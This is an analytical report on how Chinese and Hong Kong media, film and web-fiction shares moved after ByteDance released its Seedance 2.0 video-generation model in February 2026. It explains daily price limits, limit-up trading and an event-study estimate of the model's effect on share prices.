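# How Chinese share prices reacted to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in February 2026

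## What ByteDance released, and how Chinese shares trade

Seedance 2.0 is an artificial intelligence model that generates short video clips with sound. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, opened it to a limited number of users on the weekend of 7–8 February 2026. When the mainland Chinese stock exchanges opened on Monday 9 February, shares in publishers, film studios, producers of short phone dramas and AI companies rose sharply, and several reached the maximum daily gain the exchanges allow. ByteDance's own shares are not listed on any exchange, so investors who wanted a stake in its new model bought shares in other companies. It is not obvious how they expected those companies to benefit from the model.

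### The model

A user of Seedance 2.0 writes a description of a scene and can attach up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). In one of the company's demonstrations, the user supplies four images, one each for the shooting script, a character, the setting and the props, and asks for a 15-second film that combines them. The model returns a clip of 4 to 15 seconds, which can contain several shots, and generates speech, sound effects and music together with the picture. It can also change part of an existing clip or continue the action from where a clip stops. Drama makers need continuity between clips because a 90-second episode takes at least six of them, and the heroine has to look the same in each.

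Earlier versions of Seedance could already do much of this. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), a June 2025 paper by ByteDance's research group, the Seed team, describes the first version, which took text and images and could cut between shots while keeping a character recognisable. The paper's example was a five-second clip, and it described no sound. Version 1.5 added sound in December, and in *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) the team named short dramas as a use for it and added micro-drama prompts to its tests. Version 2.0 added video and audio inputs and the editing functions, and its clips failed much less often.

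Producers probably care most about the failure rate, because they pay for every attempt and keep only the good ones. Chinese producers call the repeated attempts "card drawing", and the share of clips worth keeping is the usable rate. In the technical paper *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the Seed team reported scores from 1 to 5 for clips generated from text alone, and counted 3 or higher as usable. The rivals in the table are OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo, and Kling, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

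| Share of clips scoring 3 or more | Motion | Following the prompt | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 97.6% | 85.0% | 96.3% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 46.9% | 54.3% | 96.9% |
| Kling 3.0 | 82.8% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 65.1% | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 67.1% | 53.6% | 74.4% |

Producers need clips that pass on all three counts at once, because a beautifully lit clip with a broken arm is unusable. The team did not publish the share that does, but it can be bounded from the table. For Seedance 2.0, it is about 79% if no clip failed on more than one count, and 85% if the failures overlap as much as possible. The same calculation gives 33% to 59% for Kling 3.0 and at most 47% for Seedance 1.5. That works out to about 1.2 or 1.3 attempts per usable clip for Seedance 2.0, compared with at least 2.1 for Seedance 1.5.

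ByteDance ran these tests itself, with prompts its own team chose, and 3 out of 5 is a low standard. For motion, 67% of Seedance 2.0 clips scored 4 or more. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous clips, provides better evidence. On 8 April 2026 Seedance 2.0 led its text-to-video ranking with 1450 points, 79 ahead of Veo 3.1. On the usual reading of such scores, that is a clear but not overwhelming lead, equivalent to winning roughly 61% of head-to-head votes. Investors who bought shares on 9 February had not seen this result. The Seed team also listed faults that particularly affect drama, including incorrect lip movements when several people talk. When extending an existing clip, the model scored 1.93 out of 3 for doing what the user asked, compared with 2.78 for Veo.

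Sources disagree about the video's resolution. Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance launch of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks*, cited 2K from ByteDance's website, while the Seed team gave lower native resolutions of 480p and 720p. Both may be right if the app enlarges the video afterwards. Version 1.0 worked similarly, generating video at 480p and then sharpening it with a second model.

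### The dates

Sources disagree about when testing of Seedance 2.0 began. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* dates it to Saturday 7 February, on Jimeng, ByteDance's app for AI images and video. Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *China 5* and Shah (2026), in *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.0, sparking major rally in AI stocks*, give the same date. Cheng gives Sunday 8 February. An AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026) gives Monday 9 February, which looks like a confusion with the day the model became famous.

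Saturday is the best-supported release date. Whether the release was on Saturday or Sunday doesn't matter for share prices, because the exchanges were closed both days and investors could first trade on the news on Monday. Some people must have known about the model earlier. Its identifier on ByteDance's cloud service ends in 260128, which presumably stands for 28 January 2026.

ByteDance announced the official release on Thursday 12 February. The exchanges traded on Friday 13 February, closed for the Lunar New Year, and reopened on Tuesday 24 February. The first burst of buying therefore had five sessions before the holiday, three of which came before the official release.

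### Praise, and a suspension

The most quoted early verdict came from Feng Ji, chief executive of Game Science, the studio behind the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Feng called Seedance 2.0 "the strongest video generation model" available, in Sixth Tone's translation, and declared the "childhood" of AI-generated content over. Feng also predicted, as *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector* (Cheng, 2026) reported at more length, that the cost of making ordinary video would stop following the logic of the film and television industry and would keep falling. Caixin's timeline dates Feng's review to 9 February. If that date is right, the review was at most hours old when the first investors acted on it.

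Feng runs a studio that makes expensive animation and so knows what it costs, but this was a forecast, and Feng offered no measurements. The early figures came from individual users. Tang, a professional maker of AI video, told Sixth Tone that a one-minute video now took about half a day instead of three or four days. Tang is also one of Jimeng's leading collaborators, which is a reason for some caution. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis reported that one user had made a two-minute science-fiction film for 330.6 yuan, or about $45.

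Another reviewer, Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology channel MediaStorm, posted a video on the Monday predicting an "AI tsunami" for traditional film and television. He had uploaded a photograph of his face, and the model had produced speech that sounded almost exactly like him, although he had supplied no recording of his voice. Jimeng's operators stopped accepting photos or videos of realistic people as references the same day, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Users who wanted an avatar of themselves had to record their face and voice first.

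The operators cited "user feedback". Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) noted that ByteDance had not really explained the change, and interpreted it as an attempt to limit risk before anyone forced the company to. By the official release on 12 February, the rule allowed a real person's portrait only with identity verification or prior legal authorisation. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants to put a film star in a clip without permission, but much less of one for a producer with actors under contract, and hardly one for animation, where the characters are drawings.

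### Short dramas and the companies around them

Animation matters here because Chinese phone users watch short dramas, some of which are animated. A short drama, or micro-drama, is a serial made for phones, with episodes of one or two minutes that typically end on a cliffhanger. Producers earn money from advertising or from viewers who pay to unlock further episodes. An AI comic drama (*manju* in Chinese) is an animated short drama made largely with generative AI, often from a web novel. By November 2026 the Chinese financial press was treating it as a distinct format. 金融界's *AI漫剧炸场！海外市占超90%用户破1.5亿* (2026) described it as the next Chinese format to find a worldwide audience after live-action short drama.

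Several kinds of listed company are connected to this business. COL Group and IReader publish fiction online and are IP owners, meaning they hold rights to many novels whose stories and characters can be adapted. Shanghai Film produces and distributes films, and Perfect World makes games and television series. Others run streaming platforms or sell software and computing power. Seedance 2.0 could help any of them, for example by making adaptations cheaper for the IP owners or shoots cheaper for the studio. But their shares give investors no claim on what ByteDance earns from the model, and their competitors can also use it to cut production costs.

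Chinese investors call a share bought on this sort of reasoning a concept stock, meaning one whose price moves with a fashionable theme, however small the company's business in it. Trading apps and financial sites sort shares into such themes and publish an index for each, so a buyer can go from a piece of news to a list of tickers in a minute or two. The theme may contribute little to a company's earnings. In October 2026, when AI drama was again in fashion, Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Short Drama Stocks Rise Amid Intensifying Performance Divergence* reported that shares in the sector had risen by the daily limit on consecutive days. Some companies were earning solid profits from AI drama, while others told investors that it had not yet brought in any revenue.

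### How A-shares trade

All of these price moves were in A-shares, the yuan-denominated shares of mainland companies listed in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Individual investors, rather than funds, account for most A-share trading by value. They cannot sell a share on the day they buy it, and betting against a small company is difficult for anyone. As a result, when investors get excited about a theme, there is little organised selling to hold prices down at first.

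Chinese exchanges limit how far a share price can move in a day. On the main boards of Shanghai and Shenzhen, a share may rise or fall by at most 10% from the previous day's close. The limit is 20% on ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for younger companies, and on STAR, its counterpart in Shanghai. Beijing allows 30%, but its companies play little part in this episode. The exchange rounds the limit price to the nearest 0.01 yuan. Ciwen Media, a television producer, closed at 10.89 yuan on one of the October days when it rose by the limit, so it must have closed at 9.90 the day before, and it could rise no higher than 11.98 in the next session.

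A share still trades when it is limit-up, meaning at the highest price allowed that day. Anyone willing to sell at that price can do so at once, but usually few are, so buyers queue, many of them until the close and again the next morning. A limit-up close is therefore the minimum that buyers were willing to pay, and the most they would have paid may be slightly higher or much higher.

This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. On 9 February, as Shah reported, COL Group rose 20% while Shanghai Film and Perfect World each rose 10%. All three rose by the maximum allowed, which is 20% on ChiNext, where COL trades, and 10% on the main boards, where the other two trade. The gap therefore doesn't show that investors liked COL twice as much. The same split appears whenever the theme revives. On 2 November, 证券时报's *8股20%涨停，A股午后，罕见一幕上演* (2026) counted eight short-drama and gaming shares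 at the 20% limit and more than twenty at the 10% limit.

Each day's price limit starts from the previous close, so gains compound over several days. Ignoring rounding, a share that closes up by the daily limit *L* for *n* days in a row gains (1 + *L*)ⁿ − 1.

| Consecutive limit-ups | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 107.4% |
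| 5 | 61.1% | 148.8% |

Four limit-ups on a main board therefore compound to a gain of 46.4%, and three on ChiNext to 72.8%. The last row shows the maximum possible gain under each limit over the five sessions before the holiday. The same run of limit-up prices can result from a single reassessment of the company, which the rules spread over a week, or from new buyers arriving each morning because the share rose the day before.

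Another exchange rule produces some of the most useful evidence about this run. Each day the exchanges subtract the relevant market index's percentage change from the share's. If the differences add up to 20 percentage points within three consecutive sessions on a main board, or 30 on ChiNext or STAR, the company must publish an abnormal-fluctuation notice. Two main-board limit-ups reach the threshold if the index has not moved. If the index has risen by 1.4% over those two days, the total is only 18.6, and it takes a third day of gains to trigger the notice. On ChiNext, two limit-ups are enough in almost any market. Before publishing, the company must check with its controlling shareholder whether either of them has undisclosed news that could explain the price, and then report the answer. Many companies also use the notice to tell investors how much of their revenue comes from the business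 that has attracted the buying.

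## Share prices from 9 February to the end of the month

Many of the shares that jumped when Seedance 2.0 appeared stopped rising within two sessions, while a few kept rising all week. By the end of February, mainland media shares as a group were slightly below their close on Friday 6 February, the last session before investors could trade on the news.

### Monday 9 February

COL Group, the online fiction publisher, closed on Monday at 35.28 yuan, 20% above Friday's 29.40. Both prices are calculated from the end-of-week figures that 方 (2026) compiled for the broker Kaiyuan Securities in *节后继续聚焦 AI入口商业化、重磅新游及长青游戏*. Shanghai Film and Perfect World rose by their 10% limit, and the television drama producer Huace rose by about 7%. IReader, the other listed fiction platform, also reached its limit, and Caixin reported that it and COL were still rising on Tuesday. A sub-index of culture and media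 shares gained 4.79%.

Most of the market rose that day, though. The broker 万联 (2026) put the Shanghai Composite up 1.41% at 4123.09 and the ChiNext index up 2.98%, with more than 4,300 shares gaining. The CSI 300, an index of 300 of the largest mainland companies, rose 1.4%, according to the news site IBTimes in an article also called *Seedance 2.0*. Part of the rise was a recovery from the five sessions to 6 February, when the Shanghai Composite lost 1.27% and the STAR 50, an index of large companies on the STAR market, lost 5.76%, according to the exchange's weekly bulletin, 上交所's *沪市市场运行情况例行发布* (2026). Monday's gain made up the Composite's loss from that week.

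COL and Huace both trade on ChiNext, whose index rose 2.98%. COL beat the index by at least 17 percentage points and Huace by about 4. Huace never reached its daily price limit, and beating the index by 4 points in a day is not much for a drama producer during an AI video craze.

The ranking of themes fits a reaction to Seedance 2.0 better than the ranking of industries does. Media was one of the three leading industries on Monday, but the other two, communications and conglomerates, have little to do with video. Among the themes that Chinese data services track, 万联 listed three near the top: text-to-video (called "Sora concept", after OpenAI's model), short dramas and games, and training data for AI. Anyone trading on the Seedance 2.0 news would probably have started with the shares listed under those themes. Others may have bought the same shares for different reasons, and closing prices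 can't show how much of the buying was due to Seedance 2.0.

COL's share price had already risen 53.90% between 5 and 14 January, according to a risk warning the company published under its Chinese name, 中文在线 (*股票交易风险提示公告*, 2026). ByteDance opened the model to users more than three weeks later.

### Tuesday 10 February

Tuesday's trading is a better test of the reaction to Seedance than Monday's because the overall market hardly moved. According to 万联, the Shanghai Composite rose 0.13% to 4128.37 and ChiNext fell 0.37%. Only about 2,100 shares rose, roughly half as many as on Monday. Media nevertheless led all industries, and short dramas and text-to-video were again among the leading themes.

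More than a dozen shares rose by the daily limit. 財華香港網 (2026), a Hong Kong financial news site, named nine in film and cinema. Enlight Media, a film studio, and Jetsen, which distributes film and television rights, rose 20% on ChiNext. The other seven rose 10% on the main boards: Shanghai Film, China Film, Wanda Film, Hengdian Film, the cinema chain Jinyi, the drama producer Huanrui Century, and Alpha Group, which makes cartoons and toys. Shanghai Film had now risen 21% in two consecutive trading days, reaching the limit on both.

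The buying had therefore spread from fiction and games to film studios and cinemas. A model that makes short clips cheaply may help a studio, but the benefit to a cinema operator is much less clear, and it might do some harm if people watch more AI drama on their phones. Investors had a more ordinary reason to buy cinema shares that week, because advance ticket sales for the Lunar New Year films had opened on Monday and passed 100 million yuan by 14:44 on Tuesday. 財華香港網 attributed Tuesday's rise to both Seedance 2.0 and the holiday films. Either or both could explain Wanda's limit-up, so prices alone can't show how much each contributed.

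Although a small group of shares soared, trading in the market as a whole fell. Turnover in Shanghai and Shenzhen dropped from about 2.25 trillion yuan on Monday to 2.11 trillion on Tuesday. Over the full week, investors traded 3.33 trillion yuan of Shanghai main-board shares, down 16% from 3.98 trillion the week before. The approaching long holiday may have contributed to the decline.

### The split, 11 to 13 February

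Shares in the group moved in different directions on Wednesday 11 February. IReader closed limit-up for a third day, and so did Decai, a building contractor with a small new AI drama subsidiary. Cinema chains and several short-drama shares fell hard. Tuesday's buyers could not sell until Wednesday morning, and some of the selling was probably theirs.

Jinyi's share price gives an idea of how large the reversal was. It rose by the full 10% on Tuesday but closed at 12.32 yuan on Friday, down 7.02% for the week, according to 方. That is a fall of about 15.5% from Tuesday's close if the price was unchanged on Monday, and more if it rose that day, as most shares did.

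On Thursday 12 February, IReader and Decai rose by the limit for a fourth session, bringing Decai's total gain to roughly 46%. Huanrui, which had risen by the limit on Tuesday, fell sharply, as did the film studio Bona, according to *AI漫剧概念受市场追捧 多只个股提示风险* (叶, 2026) in the Securities Times. IReader and Decai both published risk warnings that evening.

IReader still closed limit-up again on Friday, 13 February. 方 reported that it closed at 37.62 yuan, up 61.11% for the week, which implies a close of 23.35 yuan the previous Friday. Daily rises of 10% from that price, rounded to the nearest 0.01 yuan each day, give closes of 25.69, 28.26, 31.09, 34.20 and 37.62. IReader therefore rose by the maximum the rules allowed over the five sessions, so it is not known how high buyers would have bid without the limit.

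COL also owns a large library of web fiction, and its daily limit is twice as wide as IReader's, but IReader gained more than twice as much over the week. COL closed on Friday at 36.30 yuan, up 23.47% for the week but only 2.9% above Monday's close. The limit did not hold it back after Monday, since it could have risen as high as 42.34 yuan on Tuesday. The gap between the two shares suggests that investors were not making a single reassessment of what web novels are worth when video is cheap. That would probably have produced roughly similar gains, with IReader taking longer because of its tighter limit.

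This could be because COL's shares were already expensive after January, or because the two businesses differ in other ways. But people buying whatever had risen the day before would explain IReader's run of gains at least as well as a careful assessment of its novels would.

### The week by type of company

Over the five sessions, the media sector gained 3.51%, according to 方, while the CSI 300 gained 0.36%. Film shares rose the most, by 12.51%. Internet companies rose 3.43%, broadcasters 2.51%, publishers 1.77%, marketing companies 0.88% and sports companies 0.15%, while games companies fell 2.03%. Funds that hold film and television shares gained about 11.5% from Monday to Thursday. The Shanghai Stock Exchange reported that the Shanghai Composite ended the week at 4082, up 0.41%. That was about 1.1% lower than on Tuesday.

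The fall in games may have included Perfect World, one of the three shares that the first English reports singled out. 方, who recommended the share, listed the ten largest rises and falls among the companies Kaiyuan follows. Perfect World was in neither list, so its change for the week was between a fall of 5.8% and a gain of 10.1%. It rose 10% on Monday, so over the next four sessions it gained almost nothing at best and may have lost a good deal. Shanghai Film was not in the lists either. If Kaiyuan follows the company, its shares lost at least 9% between Tuesday's close and Friday's.

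The table sorts the main movers by business. Weekly changes run from the close on 6 February to the close on 13 February.

| Business | Moves in the week of 9–13 February |
|---|---|
| Owners of novels and books | IReader +61.1%, limit-up every day; COL +23.5%, nearly all of it on Monday; CITIC Press +15.9% |
| Film and television rights | Jetsen +36.3%, including a 20% limit-up on Tuesday |
| Film studios | Enlight +33.0%, including a 20% limit-up on Tuesday; Shanghai Film limit-up on Monday and Tuesday; Bona down sharply on Thursday |
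| Television and short-drama producers | Huace about +7% on Monday; Huanrui limit-up on Tuesday, down sharply on Thursday |
| Cinemas | Wanda, Hengdian and Jinyi limit-up on Tuesday; Jinyi −7.0% for the week |
| Training data and image rights | Merit Interactive, a data company, +16.4%; Visual China, which licenses stock images, +14.5% |
| Software | Kunlun Tech, which makes AI tools and runs a short-drama app, +10.2% |
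| Games | Perfect World limit-up on Monday; games companies as a group −2.0% |
| Construction | Decai limit-up from Monday to Thursday |

The shares that kept their gains mostly belonged to companies that own something to adapt or license, such as novels, film rights or pictures. Cinemas and games companies mostly lost their gains. This pattern fits the idea that cheap video makes existing stories more valuable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a list of the biggest movers leaves out similar companies whose shares hardly moved. Publishers, for example, own plenty of books, but their shares gained less than 2% as a group. The idea also doesn't explain why a building contractor's shares rose by almost half.

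### Hong Kong and abroad

Film shares rose much less in Hong Kong than on the mainland. Hong Kong sets no daily limit on share prices and lets investors sell on the day they buy, so its prices can show the full size of a reaction at once. On Tuesday 10 February, when nine mainland film and cinema shares hit their daily limits, 財華香港網 recorded gains of 6.12% for Damai Entertainment, 5.42% for the drama producer Linmon, 3.75% for Strawbear, 3.17% for Shaw Brothers and 2.93% for the ticketing company Maoyan. All five rose more than the Hang Seng index, which gained 0.58%, but less than the daily limit for mainland main-board shares.

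China Literature, Tencent's online fiction company, is the closest Hong Kong equivalent to IReader and COL. It rose 14.76% over the week to HK$39.50, more than any other Hong Kong share in 方's list. On Friday 13 February it was up nearly 8% at one point, in a falling market. iTiger's *CHINA LIT Defies Market Downturn with Near 8% Surge* (2026) linked the rise to Seedance 2.0's popularity overseas, where Elon Musk had commented, "It's happening fast." By Friday's close, the day's gain had shrunk to about 3%. This estimate uses a Thursday close of about HK$38.34, which is implied by iTiger's quoted price of HK$40.68 when the share was up 6.11%.

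China Literature gained 15%, COL 23% and IReader 61%, a wide spread for three companies with similar assets responding to the same news. The smallest gain came in the market with the fewest obstacles to selling. That would fit with mainland trading conditions having magnified the reaction, though three shares are too few to settle the matter. Soon afterwards, according to iTiger's *CHINA LIT Shares Surge Over 6% at Open* (2026), China Literature opened more than 6% higher on another day after its chief executive promised, in a Spring Festival letter to staff, to speed up its work on AI comic dramas.

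Kuaishou, whose Kling model competes directly with Seedance, closed the week at HK$68.45 and appeared in neither of 方's Hong Kong lists. If those lists draw on every share 方 recommends, Kuaishou's change for the week was between a fall of 1.4% and a gain of 4.2%. Investors may have thought that Kling would remain competitive, or that both companies would benefit as this kind of product became better known. Or they may not have cared much about even a serious setback for Kling, since it took in a little over $20 million in December and Kuaishou's market value was almost HK$300 billion.

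Foreign media shares showed no clear reaction. In New York, Sony gained 4.18% over the week, News Corp 0.98%, and Comcast, which owns Universal Pictures, 0.64%. The ten biggest fallers on 方's American list included Asana, IBM and Apple, but no Hollywood studio. Disney and Netflix were in neither the best ten nor the worst ten. If Kaiyuan follows them, their shares moved somewhere between −7.8% and +0.6%, so a modest reaction is possible. iQiyi, a Chinese streaming platform listed in the United States, was the only film and television company to fall heavily, losing 8.63% in a week when mainland film shares gained 12.51%.

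### After the holiday

Film shares fell as soon as the mainland exchanges reopened on Tuesday 24 February, after a weak holiday for cinemas. Caixin's *China's Lunar New Year Box Office Plunges 40%* (2026) reported holiday ticket sales of 5.75 billion yuan, 40% less than the year before. Analysts had expected 7.5 to 8 billion. According to the AI-written summary attached to the article, Hengdian, Bona, Enlight and the film and cinema company Omnijoi fell by 10% to 20%. Hengdian and Bona trade on the main boards, where the daily limit is 10%, so both must have fallen by the limit.

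Hengdian, whose share price had already been rising before Seedance 2.0 appeared, kept falling on Wednesday. Its two-day loss relative to the market exceeded 20 percentage points, enough to require an abnormal-fluctuation notice, 横店影视's *股票交易异常波动公告* (2026). Because the share can fall by at most 10% a day, it must have fallen by the limit or nearly the limit on both days, an actual loss of about 19%. Even after Tuesday's fall, Enlight was still somewhere between 6% and 20% above its price on 6 February.

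Shares in Maoyan, which sells cinema tickets, rose and fell with the box office. Late on 13 February they were trading at HK$7.46, up almost 4% on the day, and iTiger's *MAOYAN ENT Shares Surge Over 4% in Late Trading* (2026) linked the rise to advance sales. On 24 February they fell to HK$6.33, their lowest price since the previous May, according to iTiger's *MAOYAN ENT Shares Plunge Over 6% to Nine-Month Low* (2026). The holiday films are enough to explain both moves in shares like these, without AI as a factor.

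IReader was among the five biggest fallers in the media sector from 24 to 27 February, alongside Bona, Enlight, Hengdian and Omnijoi. The broker 金元 (2026) put the sector's loss over those four sessions at 5.10%, the worst of 31 industries, and blamed both weak cinemas and a pullback after the rise before the holiday. IReader's fall supports the second explanation, because the company doesn't depend on cinemas. CITIC Press was one of the sector's five best performers over the same period.

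Another broker's report, *DeepSeek V4 将发布，持续看好 AI 应用* (张, 熊 and 陈, 2026), gave a smaller loss for the sector, 4.44%, while the CSI 300 rose 1.08%. Either loss more than cancels the 3.51% gain before the holiday. Over the two periods combined, media shares fell between 1% and 2% from their level on 6 February, while the CSI 300 rose about 1.4%. The exact loss is uncertain because the brokers' media indexes may not have identical members.

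At the end of February, media shares were still 10.0% higher than three months earlier, according to *传媒回调行情仍在 智能新纪元撬动注意力经济* (朱, 2026). They had made no net gain after 6 February, so that rise must date from before Seedance 2.0. In the first week of March the sector fell another 6.97%, again the worst result among the 31 industries in 金元's ranking, and this time CITIC Press was among the biggest losers.

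## How much of the rise was due to Seedance 2.0

Media shares had lost their gains by the end of February, but Seedance 2.0 could still have caused the initial rise. Measuring its effect on a share price requires knowing how the share would have moved that week without the release. Nobody can observe that, so financial economists estimate it with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return they would have expected without the news.

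### The method

The researcher first chooses an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the news. *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (Li, 2025) studied 152 mainland AI shares around 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model. Li's estimation window was 120 trading days long and ended 20 trading days before the release, so it excluded the event.

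A regression of the share's daily returns on the market's returns over that window gives two numbers. Beta (β) is how much the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. Alpha (α) is its average daily gain when the market doesn't move. For any later day, the researcher can then calculate:

*expected return* = α + β × *market return*

*abnormal return* = *actual return* − *expected return*

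The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. Li used logarithmic returns, which add up exactly from day to day, whereas ordinary percentage gains compound.

The abnormal return is the part of a share's return that the market's movement doesn't explain. It includes the effects of the news under study and of any other news about the company or its industry on the same days. Separating these effects requires evidence from outside the calculation.

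### COL Group's abnormal return

COL closed 20% higher on Monday 9 February, while the CSI 300 rose 1.4%, according to the IBTimes article *Seedance 2.0*. Its abnormal return was 18.6% on the simplest assumptions, an alpha of zero and a beta of one. COL probably swings more than the index, but because the market moved so little that day, even a beta of two gives an abnormal return of 17.2%.

Alpha also matters little over one day. COL's shares had risen 53.90% in January, and if that whole rise fell inside a 120-day estimation window, it would add about 0.36 percentage points a day to alpha. But over five sessions, nearly two percentage points of further gains would count as normal for the share.

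The choice of benchmark makes more difference.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's gain on 9 February | COL's gain above it |
|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | 1.4% | 18.6 points |
| ChiNext index | 2.98% | 17.0 points |
| Culture and media sub-index | 4.79% | 15.2 points |

Comparing COL with other media companies removes the effect of news that helped all of them that day, such as strong ticket sales for the holiday films. But some of those companies also rose because of Seedance 2.0, so the comparison removes part of Seedance's effect too. The estimate of 15.2 points is therefore probably too low, and 18.6 may be too high.

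All three figures are also minimums, because the 20% limit may have pushed part of Monday's reaction into later sessions. Researchers studying markets with price limits add up returns over several days for this reason. Little of COL's reaction was delayed. Over the whole week, its shares gained 23.1 percentage points more than the CSI 300 and 20.0 points more than the media sector.

A longer window also has a drawback, because it includes more unrelated news. By Friday 13 February, COL's price could also reflect the official release of the model, other companies' AI announcements and investors' trades ahead of a ten-day break in trading.

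### What happens after a limit-up

Treating COL's gain as a minimum assumes that the news pushed the share to its limit, but sometimes traders push a share there themselves. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) analysed Shenzhen Stock Exchange trading records for 2012 to 2015, sorted by type of account, in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*. Ordinary shares there had a 10% limit, and in 21,005 cases a share closed at the upper limit. By the next morning's opening, it had gained another 2.44% on average, relative to similar shares. Shares that had risen 9% to 10% without closing at the limit opened 0.51% lower.

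Large investors can exploit this difference. Suppose news justifies a rise of 8%. If large investors buy enough to push the rise to the 10% limit, others may take the limit-up close as a sign that the price will keep rising, and pay more the next morning. The large investors don't need to agree on this secretly, because they can all see the price rising. Individuals with more than 10 million yuan in shares did trade this way, buying a net 0.69% of the company's tradable shares on the day of a limit-up and selling 0.51% the next day. Small investors mostly sold on the first day and bought on the second.

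To check that the limit itself mattered, and not just the large rise, Chen and colleagues looked at 119 loss-making companies whose daily price limit the exchange had cut to 5%. Investors can usually predict such a cut two or three months ahead, so it tells them little new about the company. After the cut, large investors bought on days when these shares rose by the 5% limit and sold the next day, but they had not traded this way around rises of more than 5% before the cut.

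Two other studies are more favourable to price limits. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) also found that Chinese shares were more likely to keep moving in the same direction the next day than to reverse, but that traders became more cautious just before a share reached its limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the same caution, especially in falling shares, and concluded that the limits steady the market. The findings about caution concern trading shortly before a share reaches its limit, so they don't contradict what Chen and colleagues found about the days afterwards.

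This means that in February some of Tuesday's gains would have followed Monday's limit-ups whatever had caused those limit-ups. It also means that a limit-up can push a share price above what the news is worth, though the excess was small on average. Chen and colleagues found that prices peaked two days after the limit-up, 2.59% above the limit-up close, and 120 trading days later were 1.21% below that close, so most of the original 10% gain survived. A limit-up therefore doesn't prove that there is a bubble, but this average covers four years of assorted news and may not apply to shares in a fashionable theme.

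About 2% of ordinary Shenzhen shares closed at the upper limit on an average day in those years, so one film company's limit-up is weak evidence that Seedance 2.0 moved its price. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the nine limit-ups in the same business on Tuesday 10 February.

### Hengdian Film rose before the release

Hengdian Film, which makes films and runs cinemas, was one of those nine. Most of its rise came before ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, although anyone counting the shares that the model lifted would probably have included it.

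The company, whose Chinese name is 横店影视, reported that its shares closed limit-up in four consecutive sessions, on 29 and 30 January and 2 and 3 February. That compounds to a gain of about 46%. It issued warnings or notices dated 31 January and 3, 4 and 10 February. According to the last, its shares gained 83.98% over the ten sessions to 9 February, while the Shanghai Composite lost 0.23%.

Only the last of the ten sessions came after the release, and the share could rise by at most 10% that day. It must therefore have gained at least 67% by Friday 6 February (1.8398 ÷ 1.10 = 1.673), about four-fifths of the total. Earlier trading also contributed more than half of the gain that triggered the notice of 10 February, which covered 5, 6 and 9 February. The market rose 1.41% on the 9th, so the share could have beaten it by at most about 8.6 percentage points that day, and the notice required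 20 over the three days.

A leak about the model seems unlikely to explain Hengdian's first limit-up, even though it came on 29 January, the day after what appears to be the date in the model's identifier. Someone with inside knowledge of an AI video model would more likely have bought shares in fiction platforms or AI video companies than in a cinema operator. Hengdian also said that it had no undisclosed news and was not involved in any fashionable theme, but this is weak evidence because it used the same standard wording in its notice after the February fall.

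The share's history is more persuasive. Hengdian (横店影视) had also beaten the market by more than 20 percentage points in three sessions in November 2024, and again in February 2025, according to the company's notices. ByteDance's research team did not describe even the first version of Seedance until June 2025, so the shares could evidently rise this sharply without it.

Hengdian's shares were expensive. They closed on 6 February at 229.65 times earnings per share over the previous four reported quarters, compared with 49.52 for the media industry, according to the 横店影视 notice of 10 February. The ratio had been 192.86 on 2 February. It somewhat overstates how expensive the shares were, because the four quarters included a heavy loss at the end of 2024. 横店影视's *2025年年度报告* (2026) put profit for 2025 at 159.2 million yuan. Based on that figure, and allowing for the ranges in Hengdian's earlier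 profit warnings, the price on 6 February was between 70 and 185 times earnings.

In the same notice, the company reminded investors that it expected to lose between 26 million and 76 million yuan in the fourth quarter of 2025. It warned of irrational speculation and said the share price might fall quickly. The shares rose by the limit again on 10 February, the date on the notice. The fall of about 19% came on 24 and 25 February, after the poor holiday for cinemas.

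Holiday ticket sales were below even their 2019 level, according to figures that iTiger published. If investors had bought Hengdian mainly because of AI video, weak ticket sales shouldn't have hurt its shares so much. Investors' hopes for the holiday films better explain why the shares rose and then fell.

### COL Group's earlier craze

COL is much more closely connected to AI video than Hengdian is, through its novels and the short dramas it makes for foreign viewers. But a month earlier, its shares had also soared over a business it wasn't in.

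COL's rise in January coincided with a craze early that month for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means adjusting web content so that AI chatbots are more likely to mention a company or its products. In its risk warning, published under its Chinese name, 中文在线, COL told investors that its main business did not involve GEO. It also expected a 2025 loss of 580 million to 700 million yuan because it was spending heavily to promote its short dramas abroad.

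COL's market value on 13 January was 57.05 times its net assets, compared with an average of 1.63 times for news and publishing companies. A large loss shrinks net assets and so inflates this ratio, but the gap is still very large. Because COL's shares can rise by half on a mistaken association, their price is a poor measure of what a new video model is worth. But the January craze doesn't explain why COL rose 20% on the first trading day after the release, since its loss forecast and denial had been public for more than three weeks by then.

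Other media shares had also risen in January. *从春节档到 AI 春晚 迎 2026 年新篇章关注 AIGC* (朱, 2026), a note dated 7 February, reported that the media sector had gained 8.4% over the previous month, while the CSI 300 had lost 2.8%. It credited the GEO craze with reviving interest in AI applications. It also mentioned the cash gifts that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were offering to win users for their AI apps before the Lunar New Year. It recommended cinema shares first and companies linked to ByteDance second.

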